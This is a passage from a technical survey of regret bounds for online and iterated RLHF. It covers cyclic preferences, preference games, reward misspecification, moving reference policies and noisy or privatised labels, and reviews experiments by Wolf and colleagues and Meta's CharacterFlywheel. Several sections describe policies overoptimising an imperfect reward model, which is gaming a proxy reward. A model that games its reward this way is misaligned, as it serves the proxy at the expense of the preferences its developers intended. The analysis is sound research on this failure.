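| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 10 |

The learner in the first row ranks the responses correctly but favours the better one too strongly. The learner in the second row has almost the right probabilities but ranks the wrong response first.

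### When preferences form a cycle

All these measures except the last, described below, compare policies by a reward, but some preferences can't be represented by any reward function. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward function would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

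A Bradley-Terry fit to cyclic preferences depends on which pairs people compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward is higher for A than for B by log 2 ≈ 0.69, and higher for B than for C by the same amount. With a uniform reference policy and η = 10, the Gibbs policy then outputs A 99.9% of the time, although most people prefer C to A.

The alternative is to judge a policy by how it fares against other policies. In the KL-regularised game, one player chooses a policy π and the other chooses an opponent π′. The first player maximises, and the second minimises,

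J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref) + (1/η)·KL(π′‖π_ref),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′, averaged over prompts. The game treats both players alike, so each can guarantee a score of one half. The only policy that does so against every opponent is the equilibrium policy π⋆, and the shortfall of any other policy is its gap to that guarantee:

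gap(π) = ½ − (the lowest J(π, π′) over all opponents π′).

In the cycle with an even reference policy, π⋆ gives each response one third of the time. A policy that always gives A has a gap of 0.19 at η = 10. Its best opponent gives C 82% of the time, and the KL penalty for always giving A accounts for 0.11 of the gap.

Kang extends temperature-zero regret to this setting by scoring each response by its win rate against π⋆. For a finite class of preference functions and a finite set of responses, the greedy learner's total regret again stays bounded, this time without a margin condition. But in the cycle, every response beats π⋆ exactly half the time, so always giving A has no temperature-zero regret, even though an opponent that always gives C would win two thirds of the comparisons. Temperature-zero regret can therefore be zero for a fixed answer that is easy to beat, and the main reason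 for using a game is that such answers exist.

### From √T to log T in the game

The learner in these proofs fits a preference function to the labels and uses that function's equilibrium policy. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) obtained the √T rate for the sum of the gaps. Wu and colleagues improved this to log T for greedy sampling, and Wang and colleagues then reduced the exponential factor in η.

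Both logarithmic proofs use a special property of the KL penalty. It makes the equilibrium policy a Gibbs policy whose "reward" for each response is that response's win rate against the equilibrium policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so each response's probability under the equilibrium policy is within a factor of e^η of its reference probability, and the ratio argument from the Bradley-Terry case still applies.

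Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that fast rates do not require KL. They model the preference probability as

P(a¹ beats a²) = μ(φ(a¹)ᵀ·Θ·φ(a²)),

where φ(a) holds the features of a response to the given prompt, μ is a known increasing function such as σ, and the unknown matrix Θ changes sign when transposed. Swapping the responses therefore turns a probability p into 1 − p. The three-response cycle fits this model if each response has its own feature and the entries of Θ for A against B, B against C and C against A are all log 2.

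The penalty can be any strongly convex function of the policy, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. Let π̂ be the equilibrium policy for the estimated preferences, X its gap, π̃ its best opponent under the true preferences, and D the distance between π̂ and π̃. Let e be the typical estimation error on responses from π̂. Leaving out constants, the proof runs as follows:

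1. Under the estimated preferences, π̂ scores at least one half against every opponent. Its gap X is therefore at most the error in its estimated win rate against π̃.
2. Every policy beats itself half the time under both the true and the estimated preferences, so this error would vanish if π̃ equalled π̂. In general it is at most e·D + e².
3. Against π̂, an opponent that copies π̂ leaves the score at ½, while π̃ lowers it to ½ − X. Strong convexity makes the score rise at least quadratically with distance from its minimum at π̃, so D² is at most of order η·X.
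4. Together these steps give X ≤ e·√(ηX) + e², which implies that X is at most of order (η + 1)·e².

The gap is therefore quadratic in the error, as in the reward-based case. Without a penalty, the third step fails and the gap is only linear in the error.

To turn this into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume that the learner already has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of feature space. A number C measures the variation in the weakest direction, and with k features of total length at most one it cannot exceed 1/k. In their greedy algorithm, the first response comes from π̂ and the second from the exploration policy. With a logistic μ, regret is at most of order

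η·k⁴·(log T)²/C or k²·√(T/C)·log T,

whichever is smaller. Neither bound is exponential in η, because the exploration policy supplies the varied comparisons that the earlier proofs had to obtain from the randomness of Gibbs policies. The result therefore does not show that a greedy learner explores well by itself. The powers of k are also costly: with ten features, C = 0.1 and η = 1, the first bound falls below T only after roughly 20 million comparisons, even ignoring constants.

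Lee and colleagues also analyse a learner that draws both responses from the exploration policy for a fixed period and then draws both from one equilibrium policy. Its regret is of order √(ηrT)/C², up to logarithms, where 2r is the rank of Θ. Under their measure, which counts only the first response, this grows faster than the regret of greedy sampling. If both responses count, the explore-first learner's regret is still of order √T, but the greedy learner's becomes linear because it keeps drawing its second response from the exploration policy.

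## Where iterated RLHF departs from the assumptions

Whichever definition of regret is used, a sub-linear bound holds only if the reference policy stays fixed, every update finds the exact Gibbs policy, and the labels follow one reward function that the reward model can represent. Iterated RLHF on a language model violates each of these conditions to some degree. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how the procedure behaves over several rounds when these conditions are not fully met.

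### Four rounds with small models

Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of people. A smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from these labels, and 6,000 steps of PPO then trained the policy to score well on it. Most results cover eight random seeds, but one configuration has only four.

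They compared reward models trained on all rounds' data, on only the newest 1,000 instructions, and on a constant-size sample drawn from all rounds. Using all the data gave the highest gold scores, most clearly when the policy's KL divergence from the supervised starting model was between 50 and 200 nats (units of KL with natural logarithms). Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the later policies' scores in this comparison stayed above zero. Gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whatever the design.

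Combining the reward models from successive rounds was less effective than pooling the data from those rounds. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. With the larger models, using the average score or the lowest score, a form of pessimism, came close to pooling by the fourth round.

The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most robust, and researchers at Anthropic had done the same when they introduced the iterated procedure in 2022. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised early and did not recover, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average but did not help the worst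 seeds recover.

The benefit of pooling and the fading gains both agree with the regret bounds, in which the average squared error shrinks as labels accumulate. If error is proportional to 1/n, the second round removes half of the first round's error, but the fourth removes only a twelfth of it. But pooling also gave the reward model four times as many labels by the last round. At equal size, the mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest labels, so the advantage probably comes from the amount of data rather than its age.

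The bounds do not predict how much the newest-only version improved. It had labels for 1,000 instructions in every round, so its guarantee is no better in round four than in round one. Yet its later policies still performed well at divergences where the first-round policy collapsed, probably because its later labels were for responses from already optimised policies, which resemble those the reward model has to score during training. The greedy bound does not account for this benefit, because its proof works equally well if all the data come from π_ref.

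The failure to recover also lies outside the theory, in which a bad policy affects later rounds only through the data it collected.

All these models are very small. The larger reward models did consistently better, so some of the remaining overoptimisation may reflect the reward models' size. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that policy size does not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but that evidence comes from a single round, so it does not show whether a much larger policy would recover from a bad round.

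### How developers reuse old comparisons

The periodic procedure that Asghari and colleagues used as a baseline is close to the theory, because each retraining uses all labels collected so far. They report that shorter periods improve the result but require training more models from scratch. Their online method avoids this retraining by using only the newest labels, so older labels affect later training only through the weights they helped produce.

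*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) gives some evidence that discarding earlier data loses information. Its experiments alternate between updating the policy and the reward model. Leaving out the first iteration's data slightly worsened the reward model and affected the policy less. The paper's explanation is that old data prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new examples. The statistical argument for pooling is different, because it also applies to a reward model refitted from scratch, which cannot suffer this forgetting but still benefits from more labels.

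*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed production account. It describes 15 versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Training for each version starts from Llama 3.1 70B, with supervised training on high-scoring responses to recent user prompts, then a small DPO stage for urgent fixes to safety and style, then reinforcement learning. The main reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model trained on consolidated preference data.

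| Procedure | Labels used for the reward model | Starting point of the policy | Target of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory | All | Reference policy | Fixed reference policy |
| Wolf and colleagues, most robust version | All | Supervised model | Supervised model |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | All | Supervised model | Moving average of the policy's weights |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | Newest batch, added to existing weights | Previous policy | Moving average of the policy's weights |
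| Nie and colleagues | Consolidated data | Llama 3.1 with new supervised training | Moving average of checkpoints |

Keeping old data is therefore common, but keeping the reference policy fixed is not.

### When the true reward lies outside the fitted class

A reward model with 70 million parameters probably cannot reproduce every judgement of one with seven billion, and no reward model reproduces people exactly. Let R° be the function in the fitted class that comes closest to R⋆, and suppose its error is at most ζ on every response. The cost of this misfit then follows from the greedy proof:

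1. The error of R° in any reward gap is at most 2ζ. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap error of e raises the expected log-loss by at most e²/8, so over t comparisons the log-likelihood of R° falls short of the true function's by at most about tζ²/2.
2. The fitted function does at least as well as R° on the data. Its summed squared error in preference probability is therefore at most 2·log(NT/δ) plus about tζ²/2, by the earlier result on inexact fitting.
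3. Dividing by t leaves an average squared error of order ζ² that no amount of data removes.
4. Moving from the data-collecting policies to p_γ, the policy in the regret bound, multiplies this error by the coverage factor e^(2η).

For some constant C, the result is

J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ C·η·e^(2η)·[log(NT/δ)/t + ζ²].

The first part adds up to the usual logarithmic regret. The second is the same in every round, so it contributes C·η·e^(2η)·ζ²·T, which is linear in T.

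Actual regret can also grow linearly. Suppose two prompts are equally common, each has two responses with equal reference probability, and η = 1. The true reward gap is 0.9 at the first prompt and 0.1 at the second, but every function in the class gives both prompts the same gap. With unlimited comparisons of both pairs, maximum likelihood estimates this shared gap as 0.48. The average regret is then 0.019 in every round, or about 190 after 10,000 rounds. Sampling error adds about 1/(2n) per round after n labels, so the regret from misfit is larger from about the 27th label on.

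Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, reach the same conclusion for a learner that observes numerical rewards and adds an optimistic bonus. Their regret bound is of order

η·[d·log(NT/δ) + T·ζ²].

The misfit term is again linear in T, but it lacks the factor e^(2η) because the learner adds ζ to its bonus and explores instead of relying on the reference policy's coverage. In the two-prompt example ζ is 0.2, so ηζ² is 0.04, about twice the actual shortfall. The algorithm needs ζ as an input. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several candidate values and selecting among them.

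The theorem's misfit term may also need a factor of d. The theorem sets the constant λ in the uncertainty formula to at least Tζ², but gives the bonus a width of only about √log(NT/δ). With ζ = 0.1, a million rounds, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the bonus cannot exceed about 0.16, ignoring constants. But before any data arrive, the estimate can be off by as much as 1, so the bonus does not guarantee optimism. A bonus wide enough to guarantee it would multiply the misfit term by d, though regret is linear with or without that factor.

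Under misfit, the choice of policy used to collect the data also matters. If the class contains the true reward, unlimited comparisons from π_ref determine the reward of every response that π_ref can give, up to a constant per prompt. If it does not, the best fit is a compromise weighted towards the responses π_ref gives most often. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to a shift in the response distribution, since the reward model is trained on the starting model's responses but then scores those of a changed policy. According to the paper, standard RLHF may therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data. Improving the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses, without new labels, led to a higher final reward.

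Under misfit, pooling lets old comparisons pull the fit towards responses that the policy no longer gives. Pooling still worked best for Wolf and colleagues, perhaps because, with only a few thousand labels, the extra data reduced sampling error more than they increased bias. With far more labels, the bias could outweigh that benefit.

### When the reference policy moves

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that practitioners periodically refresh the reference model, and analyses a process in which each round's policy influences the next round's reference. In the simplest case, each policy becomes the next reference. The rounds' reward estimates then add up in the exponent, as the greedy section showed. After k rounds their sum is k times their average, so the policy is exactly the Gibbs policy for the average estimate, with kη in place of η. For η = 1 and k = 4, the factor e^(2η)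 in the greedy bound rises from 7.4 to about 3,000.

This drift occurs even with perfect reward estimates. In the two-response example with η = 1 and a true gap of 0.5, the optimal policy relative to the original reference gives the better response 62% of the time. With a moving reference, the policy gives it 73% of the time after two rounds and 88% after four. The shortfall on the original objective is zero in the first round, 0.026 in the second and 0.17 in the fourth. It approaches 0.474 per round, so cumulative regret is linear in the number of rounds.

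Errors also persist when the reference moves, because the first reward estimate, R̂_1, stays in the sum. Later rounds can dilute its effect but not remove it. With a fixed reference, refitting replaces a bad first estimate.

A developer may want the policy to move further from the starting model, and could then measure each round against its own reference. By that standard, the four rounds above have no shortfall. The newest labels also come from a policy close to the next one, because a single update changes no probability by more than a factor of e^η. A direct jump to kη would lack such labels. But moving the reference weakens the case for relying on old data, because probabilities may have changed by a factor of up to e^(kη) since the first round, which can make its comparisons much less relevant.

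Updating the reference as a moving average slows the drift. Suppose each update computes the exact Gibbs policy, then moves the reference's log-probabilities 1% of the way towards that policy's. If the reward estimate stays the same, each update tilts the reference by a further 0.01η. The policy's effective KL strength is about 2η after 100 updates and 11η after 1,000. Asghari and colleagues and Nie and colleagues average weights instead of log-probabilities, so this is only a rough guide to their methods.

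Nie and colleagues restart from Llama 3.1, but this does not fully reset the reference either. The supervised stage trains on responses generated by earlier models and selected using a reward model, so past reward estimates influence the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

### A few large batches

The theorems let the number of rounds, T, grow without limit, but Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, the periodic procedure of Asghari and colleagues ran about eight, and Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions. With so few rounds, the rate at which regret grows with T means little, and it makes more sense to count labels.

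Suppose a developer collects a million labels in the two-response example at η = 1, with both responses in every comparison. Updating after each label gives a total regret of about 7. With four batches of 250,000, the untrained policy generates the whole first batch, for a regret of about 7,700, and the other three batches together add less than 1. The released policies are equally good, because the final estimate uses a million labels either way. If paid labellers see the first batch outside the product, its regret doesn't affect users.

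This changes when good responses are rare under the reference policy, because the learner needs several rounds to find them and compare them with one another. In the earlier ten-feature example, the batch theorem of Xiong and colleagues requires 36 rounds, far more than any of the procedures above uses.

### Updates that miss the Gibbs policy

Imperfect optimisation can also make regret linear. If the reward estimate is exactly right but training stops at a policy whose KL-regularised value is κ below the maximum, the round's regret is κ, and more labels cannot reduce it.

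The policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments were probably very far from the Gibbs policy. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 nats reduced the objective by only 0.02. If the reward scores span at least 1, the conversion from an earlier section gives η of at least 10,000, and the exact Gibbs policy would produce almost only the highest-scoring texts. In practice, the number of training steps limited how far the policy moved, and the penalty hardly mattered. These experiments therefore cannot show how regret depends on η, and they are a weak test of moving references. Policies that continued from an earlier round were penalised for moving away from their own starting point, but the penalty was so small that their failure must have been due more to their initial weights.

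Wolf and colleagues attribute that failure partly to falling entropy, meaning less varied responses from the policy. At moderate η, a Gibbs policy keeps producing different responses for people to compare. A policy trained for too long may stop doing so, and new labels then contain little information about what it should have done instead.

The divergence can differ from the one in the theory. Asghari and colleagues penalise the KL divergence from the moving average to the policy, the reverse of the usual direction, so the exact optimum is not a Gibbs policy.

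Nie and colleagues saw overoptimisation return in version 12, after many rounds of data. Under the reward model, the new version scored higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In a week-long randomised test with users, a measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and the share of people engaging hardly changed. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and considers about 60% ideal. This empirical threshold limits each update by its estimated gain instead of its KL divergence, and it has no counterpart in the regret theorems.

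A fall in engagement is not the same as regret, however, because the reward model learned mainly from annotators' preferences. The result could reflect errors in estimating those preferences or a difference between what annotators prefer and what keeps users engaged. The large gap between the two win rates suggests that estimation error contributed.

### Noisy and privatised labels

Random labelling errors are less damaging if the learner knows how often they occur. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the first greedy bound, study deliberate errors in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. To hide their preferences, people report each true label with probability α = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite label otherwise. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε gives stronger privacy.

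If the true preference probability is p, the probability in the shared labels is

½ + (2α − 1)·(p − ½).

Randomising shrinks every difference in preference probability by the factor 2α − 1. Because the proofs use squared differences, the learner needs about 1/(2α − 1)² times as many labels. For an online learner with an exploration bonus and a reward range of B, the regret bound is of order

η·d·e^(2B)·log(NT/δ)·((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))².

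Regret stays logarithmic in T, with a larger constant. The bound counts the loss from the exploring policy, which produces the second response, whereas most of the earlier bounds count the loss from the first response.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues consider this online algorithm too expensive to compute, so they tested only an offline, pessimistic version. They used a Llama model with one billion parameters and about 39,000 comparisons:

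| Privacy parameter ε | Labels flipped | Factor for extra labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 16.7 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 | 60.7% |

The starting model's win rate was 53.8%, so training at ε = 0.1 did not improve it. This is unsurprising, since the noisy labels were equivalent to only about 97 clean ones. At ε = 2 they were equivalent to about 22,500, yet the result was well below the 70.4% that DPO achieved with clean labels. Noise alone probably does not explain this difference, but there was no run of the same method on clean labels to confirm this.

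If the learner does not know the error rate, label noise makes its model misspecified. Suppose 12% of labels are flipped at random and the learner fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In the two-response example, its estimate of the gap will converge to 0.38 instead of 0.5 as labels accumulate. At η = 1, the resulting regret is 0.0018 per round. The ranking is still correct, so regret based only on the top-ranked response would be zero in the long run.

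### Labellers whose judgements change or mislead

The case for pooling assumes that old and new labels follow the same reward function, but developers often change what they ask of a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preference data, safety policies and evaluation prompts among the things that developers update repeatedly during RLHF. Nie and colleagues revised their questions to annotators as new features and failures appeared. They also drew new prompts from recent traffic for each version, whereas the theorems assume that prompts do not change from round to round.

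Suppose the true gap in the two-response example drops from 0.5 to 0 after 100,000 labels. After s further labels, the pooled estimate still contains about 100,000/(100,000 + s) of the old gap. At η = 1, this error causes a regret of about 1,600 over the next 100,000 rounds. A learner that keeps only the newest 2,000 labels incurs about 50 over the same period, half from the change and half from its smaller sample. Pooling would have been better if the gap had not changed. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model with the same standard in all four rounds, so their result in favour of pooling does not extend to labellers whose standards shift.

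If labellers are consistently misled, their mistakes become part of R⋆, so no regret measure based on R⋆ counts them as a loss. Further rounds correct a response's inflated score only if labellers notice what is wrong with the response. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which examines biases that enter through the preference data, later rounds on pooled data reduced the amplification of a bias, but win rate also improved less.
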